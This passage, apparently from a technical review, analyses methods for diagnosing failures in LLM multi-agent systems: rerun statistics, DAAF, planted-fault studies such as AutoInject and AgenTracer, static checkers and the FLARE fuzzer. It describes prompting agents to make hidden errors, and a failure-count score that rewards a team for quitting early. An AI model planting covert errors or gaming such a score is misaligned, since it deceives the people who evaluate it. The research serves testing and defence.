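A method that needs much less computation does nearly as well on the same benchmark. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in each step. The classifier found the labelled step in 27.1 percent of 218 failures, without reruns or the correct answers. Chen and colleagues' method averaged 27.6 percent without the answers. Unlike the rerun method, the classifier needed several labelled failures from the same systems to learn from.

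These scores may undervalue reruns because they measure agreement with labels that people assigned by reading traces. If a rerun showed that a step other than the labeled one determined the outcome, the benchmark would count that finding as an error.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A developer who compares two versions of a system is comparing two success rates, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, that can only be estimated. The approximate number of runs needed for each version is

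*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent, which is how often two equally good versions will appear different. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance, called its power, of detecting a difference of the stated size.

| Success rate before the edit | Success rate after it | Runs per version |
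|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 70 percent | 21 |
| 30 percent | 50 percent | 91 |
| 95 percent | 99 percent | 282 |

The last row resembles the report on Milan if the agent picks the wrong city in one run out of twenty and a better prompt reduces this to one in a hundred, though the formula is less accurate for such rare failures. FAMAS took 136 minutes to rerun a long task 20 times, or about seven minutes per run. At that speed, testing a single edit with 91 runs of each version would take more than 20 hours if they ran one after another.

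One successful replay proves very little by comparison. Suppose a system succeeds in 30 percent of runs, a good edit raises this to 70 percent, and one edit in five is good while the rest do nothing. After a single successful replay, the probability that the edit is good is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37

The edit is still more likely to be useless than useful. Three successes in three replays raise the probability that it is useful to 76 percent. Trying many edits once each increases the chance that a useless one will appear to work. With ten useless edits, at least one will appear to work 97 percent of the time.

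DoVer's rule of two successes in three runs is stricter, but it works well only for tasks that almost always fail. If a run succeeds 10 percent of the time without the edit, a useless edit passes in about 3 percent of cases. That rises to 22 percent of cases if runs succeed 30 percent of the time, and to 50 percent if they succeed half the time.

If a prompt or rule harms many tasks, developers can run each version once on 91 different tasks instead of repeating one task. They then learn how the edit affects the system in general, which is closer to what they need to know about a defect.

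### Repairs to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues tested repairs of this kind on ChatDev. Clearer role prompts raised the share of programming tasks it completed from 25.0 to 34.4 percent. Changing the system's structure to add a check of the finished program against the overall task raised the share to 40.6 percent.

Both changes address modes on the MAST list, so the result suggests that sorting failures by type can lead to useful repairs. But the three percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, and with so few tasks even the larger gain could be chance. Reliably distinguishing 25 from 40.6 percent would take about 140 runs per version. The totals also don't show whether any tasks got worse, since five more successes could mean that five tasks improved, or that eight improved and three got worse.

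Nearly 60 percent of the tasks still failed under the better version. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the failures they identified require more complex solutions.

A later project automated the search for such solutions. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) started from a version of MetaGPT in about 400 lines of code and had a language model revise it repeatedly. Some experiments allowed changes only to the agents' definitions and communication, while others allowed new checks or a different number of agents. The search scored each version with the model that labels MAST failures:

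score = 1 / (1 + number of failures found)

This score rewards runs that get few failure labels from the labelling model, whether or not they finish the task. A team that delivers a working program after two labelled mistakes scores 0.33, while a team that gives up immediately and gets one label, for stopping too early, scores 0.5. Any search that relies on such a score needs a separate test of whether the final product works.

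### DAAF and its five editable parts

Both DoVer and the ChatDev experiments rely on a person or a model to work out what to change in the program. In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this change from a failed run. They tested this on a telecom customer-service agent in the τ²-bench benchmark, which simulates the customer and automatically checks whether the task succeeded.

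The system had five parts that DAAF could change, each with a replacement written in advance:

- the support procedure, which could change from a manual to a workflow
- the policy text, which could gain guidance on handling evidence
- the agent's instruction
- its system template (the instruction and the template could each gain a fixed passage on diagnosis or verification)
- a setting for parallel tool calls, which could be switched off.

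DAAF chooses one of these replacements, recommends no change, or leaves the case unresolved. It doesn't write new text.

To learn what each replacement does, Yuan and colleagues took 220 training tasks and ran each one with no replacements, then with one, two, and so on up to all five. They did this in two random orders and twice per order, for a total of 5,280 runs. The effect of replacing part *c* is

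φ<sub>c</sub> = average of [*R*(*P* with *c* added) − *R*(*P*)]

where *P* is the set of replacements already in place when *c* is added, and *R* is the success rate. The average covers the different orders. If two replacements do nothing separately but fix the task together, each gets an effect of 0.5, whereas testing them one at a time would have missed both. A model then learned to predict these effects from the customer's request and the record of the run. A separate detector estimated from signs such as tool errors and customer complaints whether the run had failed in the first place.

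The final test used 114 tasks that were not in the training set, of which the unedited system had failed 83 and completed 31. Each method was applied three times:

| Percent | Failures where it chose a part that works | Failed tasks recovered | Earlier successes lost | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rerun | – | 12.05 | 26.9 | 28.66 |
| Language model with the trace and a list of the parts | 40.96 | 35.74 | 19.35 | 47.95 |
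| DAAF | 80.72 | 62.65 | 3.23 | 71.93 |

Running the same program again turned 26.9 percent of the earlier successes into failures. A developer who saw such losses after an edit could easily blame the edit. Yuan and colleagues do not give the percentage, but it follows from their other totals.

GPT-5.6-luna, the language model that also ran the agent, did poorly at choosing a part. With the full trace, it was less than four points more accurate than picking one of the five at random, which would have been right 37.35 percent of the time. The step accuracy of current models on Who&When is therefore a poor guide to how well they can identify what to edit.

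### One repair for every task

DAAF's own success may have a simpler explanation than good diagnosis. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its proposed edits that were right with the share of failures it got right, was 68.02 percent. DAAF was right on 67 of the 83 failures. The usual formula then gives

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × 67 / (114 + 83) = 0.6802

if DAAF proposed an edit for all 114 tasks, including the 31 that had succeeded. Yuan and colleagues write that the higher recovery does not come from applying more edits indiscriminately, but this calculation suggests that DAAF edited every time.

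DAAF also seems to have made the same edit nearly every time. Four of the five replacements, used alone, changed the outcome in only about 1 percent of cases. The average over all five was 11.36 percent, so the fifth must have changed it in roughly half. When Yuan and colleagues later tested a second edit on top of DAAF's first, their four candidates were every part except the support procedure, so DAAF had probably replaced that part in almost every case. A rule that always replaces it might do just as well, but the paper's main comparison doesn't include one.

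If so, the experiment identified the support manual as a defect, and the developer should replace it permanently instead of diagnosing each failed run. The evidence came from the 5,280 training runs, which provided 880 comparisons for each replacement between a version with it and one without. That is plenty to estimate an average effect, but two runs per version provide little evidence about any single task.

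The gains held on unseen tasks, and a second repair increased them. The training runs had indicated that changing the agent's instruction would help most once the first repair was in place. On the test tasks, this change raised recovery from 62.65 to 81.53 percent, a gain of 18.88 points (95 percent confidence interval 10.84 to 26.91). The other three candidates made no clear difference.

The new instruction had almost no effect on its own. One defect can hide another in this way, because better instructions don't help an agent that is following a bad procedure. A developer who tested each edit separately on the original system would have discarded the second-best repair. Across all five parts, 11.36 percent of replacements changed the outcome when made alone, compared with 31.02 percent when combined with others. Some of that increase may be due to chance. A task that always fails has the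 same outcome on every run, but once a repair makes success possible, two runs of the same version can easily differ.

There was little sign of regression, with only 2.15 percent of the earlier successes failing after both repairs. But that figure is based on 31 tasks, and the automatic check tests only whether the task succeeded, so it wouldn't detect an agent that had become slower or less polite. The test tasks also came from the same telecom setting as the training tasks, and the agent used the same model throughout.

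DAAF can only choose from parts that someone has already listed and written a replacement for. In ShortsMaker, the right fix is to change the speaking-order rule, but DAAF could recommend this only if the developer had listed that rule and not just the four agents' prompts.

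## Faults planted on purpose

Nobody knows for certain what caused most natural failures, so it is easy to mistake a wrong diagnosis for a right one. With fault injection, researchers avoid this problem by planting a known fault in a working system, running the system and recording what happens.

### One false price

Suppose the web agent in the museum run had correctly reported the Sunday prices, $25 and $12, and the planner had answered $62. A researcher intercepts the web agent's message, replaces those prices with the weekday ones, and lets the other agents continue. If the planner answers $50, the fault has spread. If the checker reopens the page and finds the right prices, the team has corrected the fault. An agent may also detect the fault without correcting it, for example by objecting that the prices look wrong. Or the fault may have no effect because no later agent uses the message.

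The researcher knows where the planted fault is without asking an annotator, but who is responsible for the failure can still depend on the definition used. Under the rule Chen and colleagues used for TraceElephant, the checker is to blame if its job included comparing prices with the page, even though the false price entered earlier. Labels from planted faults normally mark where the error entered.

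The researcher could instead add a sentence to the web agent's prompt telling it to read the first column of any price table. Unlike the altered message, which is a mistake in one run, the altered prompt is a defect that can affect every run.

### Teams with one faulty agent

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways of planting faults in six systems. AutoTransform has a language model rewrite an agent's prompt so that the agent keeps doing its job but makes errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject intercepts the agent's messages and replaces some of the lines in each, by default a fifth, with wrong ones. AutoInject gives more control, because an agent with a rewritten prompt sometimes makes no errors.

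The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with one faulty agent at a time. The tasks were programming, arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translation, and judging which of two answers was better. Two of the systems did only the programming tasks.

| Structure | Systems | Agent made faulty | Average loss of performance (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The programmer in both | 23.7 |
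| Flat: agents talk to each other as equals | Camel, SPP | The assistant; the programmer | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical: a higher agent oversees others that talk to each other | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater; the solver | 5.5 |

The ranking was the same for both models and both methods, but the size of the hierarchical advantage is uncertain. The paper's conclusion gives losses of 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the hierarchical structure under the two methods, which can't average to 5.5. These two figures may be left over from an earlier version of the paper.

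It is also unclear whether hierarchy itself protected these teams. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a higher agent that sees several answers to the same subtask. In MAD, a judge hears two debaters, so one of them can be wrong without ruining the result. The linear teams had only one programmer. A linear team that compared code from two independent programmers might do as well as MAD. The experiment tested only two systems per structure, so it can't separate the effect of hierarchy from the effect of having several answers to compare.

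Both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to losses in a current team. It is hard to predict even whether a newer model would raise or lower them. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o barely changed the average loss under AutoInject, from 12.1 to 11.3 percent, but raised the loss under AutoTransform from 11.4 to 18.2 percent. GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make hidden errors.

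Some planted errors improved the results. In one Camel run, the code for Fibonacci numbers already had a wrong return value when AutoInject added a second error, a wrong condition, below it. The other agent noticed the new error and asked for a correction, and the programmer fixed both. MAD's score for judging answers rose by as much as 12.1 percent with planted errors. A measured loss is therefore the damage from the fault minus the benefit of any extra checking it provokes.

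More obvious faults can do less damage for the same reason. When the researchers raised the share of wrong lines in an affected message from 40 to 60 percent, three of the six systems did better. Syntax errors generally did less harm than semantic errors, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0. In another case, all six systems accepted code that was still wrong after the comment "Corrected the bug" was added to it.

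### Faults in tools and messages

*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a test program that sits between an agent and its tools and changes what the tools return. The program introduces twelve types of fault, grouped into tool execution, data quality and security. Five agent configurations each took 120 tests, ten for each type of fault. The number of tests passed ranged from 77 (Llama) to 105 (DeepSeek).

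On average, the agents passed about 92 percent of the tests with execution faults and the same share with security faults, but only 48 percent of those with poor data. This fits the results with code. A wrong value can look correct, so it is harder to notice than a tool that fails to run. The tests cover single agents, so they don't show whether a second agent would have caught the bad data or passed it on.

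Another 2026 tool, llmmas-otel, can plant faults between agents as well. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built it on OpenTelemetry traces. It offers these faults:

| Where | Available faults |
|---|---|
| Message being sent | Delay it, drop it or cut it short |
| Message being received | Delay or drop it |
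| Tool call | Delay, missing tool, timeout or malformed result |
| Model call | Delay, rate limit, timeout, network error or malformed reply |

A developer can restrict a fault to a particular agent, phase or pair of agents. The trace records the fault and the rule that triggered it in the same span as the normal operation, so the developer can compare a faulty run with a normal one.

The published test used only delays. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed either the first model call or the message from planner to programmer by one second, then divided the extra running time by the delay. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition. In a simple two-agent team, the ratio averaged 1.05 for the model call and 1.30 for the message. In ChatDev, the averages were 48.1 and 59.2, and the medians were 13.9 and 6.6.

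They attribute the ChatDev figures to a small delay cascading through many later interactions. This is doubtful, because a one-second pause doesn't change what the agents read and would rarely trigger a timeout. Random variation between runs is a more likely explanation. If the running time of a ChatDev task has a standard deviation of five minutes, the difference between two averages of 150 runs has a standard error of about 35 seconds, so a gap of 48 or 59 seconds could easily occur without any delay. Comparing two sets of normal runs would show how large a gap arises by chance. The test measured only time, so it doesn't show how often ChatDev delivers a working program after a message is dropped or cut short.

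### How AgenTracer makes its labels

Every planted fault comes with a label, so a large collection of them can be used to train a judge. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected runs from six multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and AutoGen, and automatically labelled nearly 2,500 failures. Jiang and colleagues trained their classifier on this collection, called TracerTraj.

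A language model corrupts one action in a successful run, and the system reruns everything after that action. If the run now fails, the researchers add it to the collection and label it with the corrupted step. If it still succeeds, they try another step.

When a run has failed naturally, a language model that has the correct answer proposes a correction to the first step without giving the answer away, and the system reruns the remaining steps. If the run still fails, the model corrects the second step instead, and so on until a run succeeds. The step whose correction led to success is labeled the decisive error. DoVer also uses this counterfactual replay, but here it serves to produce labels.

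The agents' randomness can make both kinds of label wrong. Suppose half the planted faults are harmless, the other half always cause a failure, and a rerun fails one time in five anyway. Then one in six failures in runs with planted faults would be unrelated to the fault. For natural failures, suppose the real error is at step 5 and any rerun has a 20 percent chance of succeeding by luck. The search would stop before step 5 in 59 percent of runs, since the chance that all four earlier reruns fail is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Rerunning from the same points without any edit would show how large this effect is.

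The choice of steps may also bias the collection. The published algorithm picks steps for planted faults at random, but the model's instructions are to pick the most critical step. If the model chose, the collection has too many faults at steps where a model predicts damage.

### Training the AgenTracer judge

The judge is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which learns by reinforcement. It reads a log and gives eight answers, each naming an agent and a step. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward is

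*R* = ½ × exp(−(*t̂* − *t*\*)² / 2) + ½ × *r*<sub>agent</sub>

where *t̂* is the step the judge named, *t*\* is the labelled step, and *r*<sub>agent</sub> is 1 for the right agent and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with the right agent earns 1 for the exact step, 0.80 for an adjacent step and 0.57 for a step two away. This partial credit gives the model something to learn from even when it rarely finds the exact step.

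On Who&When, whose logs were not in the training data, the judge improved greatly on the untrained model. These are its scores without the correct answer to the task:

| Step accuracy (percent) | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| AgenTracer's judge | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with a prompt only | 38.8 | 19.0 |

The small judge therefore matched a much larger model from 2025. Larger models from 2026 have since scored higher with a plain prompt on part of the same logs, so the small judge is now useful mainly because a company can run it cheaply on its own computers.

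Jiang and colleagues ran the judge on all 184 logs, and it found the right step in 49 of them (26.6 percent). This is fewer than the 59 logs implied by the scores Zhang, Wang and colleagues report for the judge when it isn't given the correct answers.

They also gave the judge's explanations to three multi-agent systems as advice for another attempt, over three rounds. Performance rose by 4.8 to 14.2 percent, and two self-criticism methods did worse in the same comparison. Some of the gain may be luck, because the comparison did not include rerunning the systems unchanged.

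### Aegis and runs with several faults

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues built a larger collection from planted faults alone. The paper is unrelated to the study of the same name that labelled 142 failed runs by their first failed subtask. The collection has 9,533 failed runs from six systems, with an average of 2.6 faults per run. The faults follow the 14 failure modes in MAST.

*Aegis* started with tasks that a system had solved using GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. Another model then received a plan, such as making the programmer withhold information and the tester skip a check. To carry out the plan, it either altered what each chosen agent read or replaced what the agent wrote. *Aegis* kept only the runs that failed. Each run's label lists the agents and failure modes in the plan but, unlike a label in AgenTracer, doesn't identify a step.

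Many of the plans did not cause a failure:

| System | Plans that caused a failure (percent) | Average number of agents targeted |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Debate | 76.5 | 1.9 of 3 |
| Magentic-One | 54.5 | 1.0 of 5 |
| MacNet | 51.4 | 3.6 of 4 |
| AgentVerse | 43.8 | 3.0 of 4 |
| DyLAN | 34.1 | 2.9 of 4 |

Surprisingly, MacNet still succeeded nearly half the time with faults in almost all of its agents. Some of these faults were probably too weak to matter. Others may have been serious but corrected by other agents, and those would help a developer learn which checks work. The collection leaves out both kinds because they aren't useful for judging failed runs.

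Kong and colleagues checked the labels by having three experts classify 100 of the runs without seeing the plans. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.85 and with the planted labels at an average of 0.81. The planted faults are therefore recognisable examples of their types, but they may still be easier to find than natural ones.

The researchers also compared the text of the planted failures with that of natural ones from MAST and Who&When. After they removed timestamps and file paths, the three collections overlapped heavily, and the planted runs were about as far from one natural collection as the two natural collections were from each other. But the comparison uses whole logs, and most of a log concerns the task, so two runs about the same task can look alike even if one has a blatant error and the other a subtle one.

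### Are planted faults easier to catch?

An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that planted faults can be much easier to catch than natural ones, although they ran it for another purpose. They tried to protect the Self-collaboration team by telling every agent to challenge the others' work and adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages. They measured the share of 164 programming problems that the team solved:

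| Problems solved (percent) | Original team | With challenges and an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| No planted faults | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| Faults planted by AutoTransform | 43.3 | 75.0 |
| Faults planted by AutoInject | 40.9 | 73.8 |

The paper's best-known figure, a recovery of 96.4 percent of the lost performance, comes from the second row. AutoTransform reduced the number of problems the team solved by 54, and the extra checks recovered 52. For the original team, which failed 39 problems without any planted fault, the same checks produced a net gain of only one. A developer who had tested the checks only on planted faults would have greatly overestimated how much they help with the team's ordinary failures.

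Part of the reason may be how researchers choose where to plant faults. *Aegis* and AgenTracer both start from runs that succeeded, so the system can do every task they include. A checker built on the same model can often repair such a run because it can do the task too. A natural failure may occur because the model can't do the task, in which case the checker can't do it either.

A single planted fault is also simpler than many natural failures. Removing it should restore the original success, but in the example of two wrongly copied city populations, correcting one figure still left a wrong answer. *Aegis* gets closer to such cases by planting several faults in a run, but it doesn't test whether each one was needed for the failure.

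### Training on planted faults, testing on natural ones

Kong and colleagues trained small open models as judges on planted faults and tested them on natural ones, which is the most direct way to check whether planted faults can replace natural ones. They tried supervised training, in which the model copies the correct answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for its own answers. The scores below are F1 for naming the faulty agents, so both missed agents and wrongly blamed ones lower them.

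| Model and training | Planted faults, before and after (percent) | Who&When, before and after (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 27.6 → 60.0 | 40.9 → 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement | 27.6 → 35.4 | 40.9 → 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised | 35.8 → 76.5 | 49.9 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reinforcement | 35.8 → 49.7 | 49.9 → 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised | 21.3 → 64.8 | 27.8 → 45.5 |
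| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement | 21.3 → 45.9 | 27.8 → 50.9 |

For all three models, supervised training produced larger gains on planted faults, and reinforcement learning produced larger gains on natural ones. Under supervised training, the largest model improved by 41 points on planted faults and by one point on Who&When. Even that one-point gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used Who&When scores to decide how long to train. Accuracy on Who&When peaked after two passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on planted faults kept rising. The researchers conclude that longer training taught the model the style of their synthetic data.

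Part of the gain on planted faults may come from learning how many agents to blame. In MacNet, where the average plan targeted 3.6 of the four agents, a judge that always blamed all four would have an F1 of about 95 percent. Across the five systems in the earlier table, the same rule would score about 84 percent, higher than the best model in the experiment, though the test used a somewhat different mix of systems. Learning to blame several agents does not help on Who&When, which labels one agent per failure.

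Identifying failure types transferred even less well than identifying the agents responsible. After supervised training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 27.5 percent at naming the types of planted faults but 9.9 percent on Who&When, where random guessing scored 8.7 percent. Another language model had assigned the failure types on Who&When from written explanations, so labeling errors may explain some of the difference.

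Jiang and colleagues report a similar drop for ASCon, whose step accuracy was 63.3 percent on TracerTraj and 20.1 percent on Who&When. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no training on either, went from 32.7 to 22.3 percent, so Who&When seems harder in general, but not by enough to explain ASCon's 43-point drop. The planted faults may not be the cause, because they make up only part of TracerTraj and the two datasets also differ in their systems and tasks. A cleaner experiment would train one judge on planted faults and another on natural failures from the same system, then test both on further natural failures from that system.

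On natural failures, ASCon was more useful as input to another model than on its own. DeepSeek alone found the right step in 41 of the 184 logs, and ASCon alone in 37. When the researchers added ASCon's probabilities for each agent and step to DeepSeek's prompt, DeepSeek found the right step in 80. Choosing perfectly between their two separate answers would have given at most 78, so DeepSeek must sometimes have picked a step that was neither its own original answer nor ASCon's top-ranked one. The benefit of adding ASCon's probabilities ranged from 3 percentage points for one existing method to 21 for DeepSeek. The overall gain of 12.5 points that Jiang and colleagues report compares the best combination with the best method without ASCon.

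Planted faults are probably most useful to a developer when they imitate failures the system has already had. If a web agent once confused two columns of prices, the developer can plant that confusion in other tasks and count how often the checker detects it. The developer should also apply the checker to some normal runs, to measure how often it reports a fault when nothing is wrong.

The developer can also plant defects that neither collection contains. *Aegis* and AgenTracer always label an agent as the cause of a failure, so a judge trained on their labels gets no examples of failures caused by a speaking-order rule. In a working version of ShortsMaker, a developer could forbid consecutive turns, let the program loop, and check whether a judge blames the director or identifies the changed setting.

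## Tests and code checks that look for defects directly

The ShortsMaker rule against consecutive turns is in the program's code, so a developer could find it without running anything. Static checks also examine code without running it. Other methods generate tests and run the program on them to try to make it fail. Both approaches can expose a problem before any user encounters it.

### Agentable and its eight defect types

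Ning, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Detecting the Defects of the Large Language Model-based Autonomous Agents*, present Agentable, a static checker for agents written in Python. To decide what it should look for, they collected 6,854 posts from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. They kept 331 that contained code and had an accepted answer with a clear cause, and sorted these into eight types of defect. They then ran Agentable on 84 open-source agents and checked a sample of its reports by hand:

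| Defect type | Example | Reports | Correct in the sample (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable model | A model trained only on code has to run the agent | 76 | 93.0 |
| Faulty tool registration | A tool has no name or description | 110 | 90.4 |
| Unhandled model output | The program stops when it can't parse a reply | 56 | 75.0 |
| Faulty tool result | A function inside the tool returns nothing | 140 | 80.7 |
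| Clash with a trigger word | A tool named "Final" makes the agent end the run | 2 | 50.0 |
| Unchecked tool call | The agent calls a tool without checking that it exists | 21 | 94.1 |
| Faulty model call | The access key for the model is empty | 139 | 86.0 |
| Package overlap | The agent and a tool use the same package, perhaps in different versions | 345 | 100.0 |

Agentable builds a code property graph, which combines the syntax of the code, the order in which its statements can run and how data moves through it. It uses the graph to find where the program sets up its model, agent and tools. Fixed rules then handle simple comparisons, such as whether a tool's name matches a trigger word. GPT-4o-mini handles questions of meaning, such as whether a tool's description fits its code. The SmolAgents error of listing "request" instead of "task" was a similar mismatch, but in a manager's prompt.

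Of the 339 sampled reports, 301 were correct, a precision of 88.8 percent. The package reports raise this figure, but they are weak evidence of a defect. Agentable produces one whenever an agent and a tool share a package, and it can't determine whether the versions conflict, so Ning and colleagues call these reports warnings. Without them, 226 of 264 sampled reports were correct, or 85.6 percent, which is still precise enough to be useful.

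The researchers measured Agentable's recall, the share of existing defects it finds, by modifying one open-source agent to make 78 test projects with one defect each. Agentable found 71 of the defects, or 91.0 percent. The researchers based these on defects Agentable had already found in real projects, so its recall for defects in general is probably lower.

The study excluded multi-agent systems, and Agentable doesn't support them. Agentable could still check the tools of each agent in a team, but none of its eight defect types covers a bad handover or speaking-order rule. Some of the types have close equivalents in teams. For example, a team that stops at the word TERMINATE could end too early if a web agent quoted a page containing that word.

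### Static checks for teams

More recent checkers can analyze multi-agent programs, though each checks for a narrower set of problems. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes IAL-Scan, which checks for loops that could run without limit. IAL-Scan supports eight frameworks, including AutoGen.

IAL-Scan builds a graph of which steps can follow which, including links that the framework creates without an explicit call, such as when a group chat returns the turn to an earlier agent. It then finds the loops in this graph, keeps those that call a model or tool or lengthen the conversation on every pass, and checks whether a limit covers the whole loop. Suppose an evaluator keeps sending drafts back to a writer until it approves one. A cap of ten turns on the writer limits the work on each draft, but not the number of drafts. The evaluator's approval doesn't count as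 a limit either, because it may never come.

IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops in 6,549 projects. GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74 reports, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by reading the code. Fourteen of these were group chats with no turn limit. The filter was somewhat unstable: two more runs on the same candidates kept only 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases.

The researchers also found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed by reviewing the reports of a coding agent and a prompted language model. That would put recall at 68 out of 75, or 91 percent, but they ran this comparison only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate and did not search the other 6,285 for missed loops.

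A confirmed IAL-Scan report means that a limit is missing, even if no one has seen the program loop. The tool would also be little help with ShortsMaker, because a cap on messages would probably pass its check without giving the director a second turn.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks the structure of a workflow more broadly, converting programs from AutoGen and three other frameworks into a common graph and running six checks on it. In their example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent emails still go out, so a test with an urgent email would pass. The checker finds the dead end and prints the path that leads to it.

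Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows that they had built themselves, and 27 percent had a structural defect such as a dead end. They warn that this figure is not an estimate of how common such defects are in practice. None of their six checks tests whether an agent needs two turns in a row. Such a check would require information about the agent's job, which most programs keep in the prompts.

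### How FLARE works

FLARE, Hui and colleagues' testing tool, reads the prompts and code, then runs the program. It is a fuzzer, meaning it automatically generates many varied tests and uses their results to choose the next ones.

A language model first writes a specification of the program. The model receives the program's code, which contains the prompts and agent descriptions, and an explanation of the framework's rules. The specification has four components:

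- how the agents depend on one another and in what order they may speak
- how a run should end
- what each agent should take in and produce
- which tools each agent should call, and with what arguments.

Another model call lists the possible behaviours. For each agent, the list contains its separate tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour: giving no valid output for three turns in a row, continuing after the work is done, and acting outside its role. For the team, FLARE lists the speaking orders that the program's rules and the agents' dependencies allow.

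Two measures of coverage use these lists. Intra-agent coverage is the share of listed behaviours that occurred in at least one test, and inter-agent coverage is the share of allowed speaking orders that did. A language model matches each log to the lists with some leeway, for example by merging consecutive messages from the same agent.

Every test starts from a seed, which consists of a user request, the model settings and the initial order of the agents. FLARE picks one agent and changes its temperature, its model family, both or neither. If the program allows a free speaking order, FLARE may also shuffle the initial order. It keeps the request fixed, because a different request could need a different specification. (According to the paper's introduction, FLARE also varies the request, but the description of the method rules this out.) When a test increases coverage, FLARE becomes more likely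 to reuse that seed and that kind of change.

After the time limit, two agents judge the logs. A failure agent compares each log with the specification and reports violations, and a judge agent reviews the reports. They exchange messages until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. Both see the speaking order, the tool calls, a flag for loops and timeouts, and only the first, middle and last sentences of each message. If a web agent gives a wrong price in the third sentence of a seven-sentence message, the two agents can't see it there, though they might still notice it in the record of tool calls or in a later message.

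### One test of ShortsMaker

Hui and colleagues follow a single test of ShortsMaker through this process. The specification gives the director two tasks, generating the video and then ending the run. The speaking order is fixed, so FLARE doesn't shuffle it. FLARE changes one agent's model settings and runs the program.

The log matches the allowed order, so inter-agent coverage is 100 percent. All the normal behaviours have occurred, but two kinds of misbehaviour have not. The program's reported intra-agent coverage is 85.7 percent, which fits 12 behaviours out of 14. The test increased coverage, so FLARE raises the weights of this seed and this kind of change.

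If the agents in a log keep talking after the video exists, the log violates the component on how the run should end. FLARE's results for ShortsMaker include one termination failure, two failures involving tools and one in an agent's own task, but no speaking-order failures. FLARE therefore presumably counted the loop as the termination failure, although the speaking-order setting causes it. FLARE reports which component was violated and quotes the relevant part of the log, but a person still has to work out which setting to change.

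FLARE takes its specification from the program itself, so it can find failures only where the program departs from its own instructions, as ShortsMaker does. If the museum team's prompts had told every agent to use weekday prices, the specification would probably have included that mistake, and the judges would have accepted $50 as the answer for a Sunday.

### Results on 16 programs

The evaluation used 16 open-source AutoGen programs of 80 to 550 lines. Three of the researchers reviewed the specifications and found 61 of the 64 components correct. Two of them worked independently, and their agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.85. The three errors concerned ambiguous settings for free discussion.

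FLARE reported failures in 14 of the 16 programs:

| Type of failure | Number | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| An agent did its own task wrongly | 25 | Departing from its instructions (15) |
| Tool use | 16 | A tool error from which the system did not recover (7) |
| Ending the run | 11 | Reaching the limit on rounds (6) |
| Relationships between agents | 4 | Speaking in the wrong order (4) |
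| Crash | 5 | – |

These numbers come from the paper's tables, which differ from its text in places. The tables list five violations of a stopping condition and six runs that reached the limit on rounds, while the text lists six and four. The introduction reports 61 functional failures in addition to the five crashes, while the tables show 56. The tables are more likely to be right because the counts for individual programs add up to the tables' totals.

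FLARE's average inter-agent coverage was 96.9 percent, compared with 87.4 percent for the best-performing baseline overall. Most of this gap comes from one program, a chess simulation in which FLARE covered every allowed order and all three baselines covered none. Without that program, the averages would be 96.7 and 93.2 percent. Covering the chess program is a real advantage, but one program is little evidence that FLARE searches better in general.

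FLARE's intra-agent coverage was barely higher than the best baseline's, at 91.4 percent in the tables (91.1 in the abstract) against 90.1 percent. The measure is also hard to interpret because misbehaviour counts towards it, so a team that always behaves well can't reach 100 percent. Yet a program that creates games reached 100 percent with no reported failures. Unless its list of behaviours contained no misbehaviour, either the model that measured coverage recorded misbehaviour that didn't happen, or the judges overlooked real misbehaviour.

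High coverage doesn't mean the program worked either. All the agents can send messages in an allowed order and still produce a report on the wrong city.

### Separating the search from the test oracle

FLARE found 56 functional failures and the baselines found none, but the baselines had no way to detect functional failures. LLM-Fuzzer varies the user's request to provoke harmful output, while PythonFuzz and Frelatage vary a program's inputs to make it crash. If one of them had triggered the Milan report, it would have recorded the run as a success.

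Crashes are the only kind of failure that all four tools could detect, so they allow the fairest comparison. FLARE found five, LLM-Fuzzer six, Frelatage four and PythonFuzz two. One of LLM-Fuzzer's crashes came from overfilling the model's context window, an attack outside FLARE's purpose. These numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that FLARE's search finds more failures than LLM-Fuzzer's.

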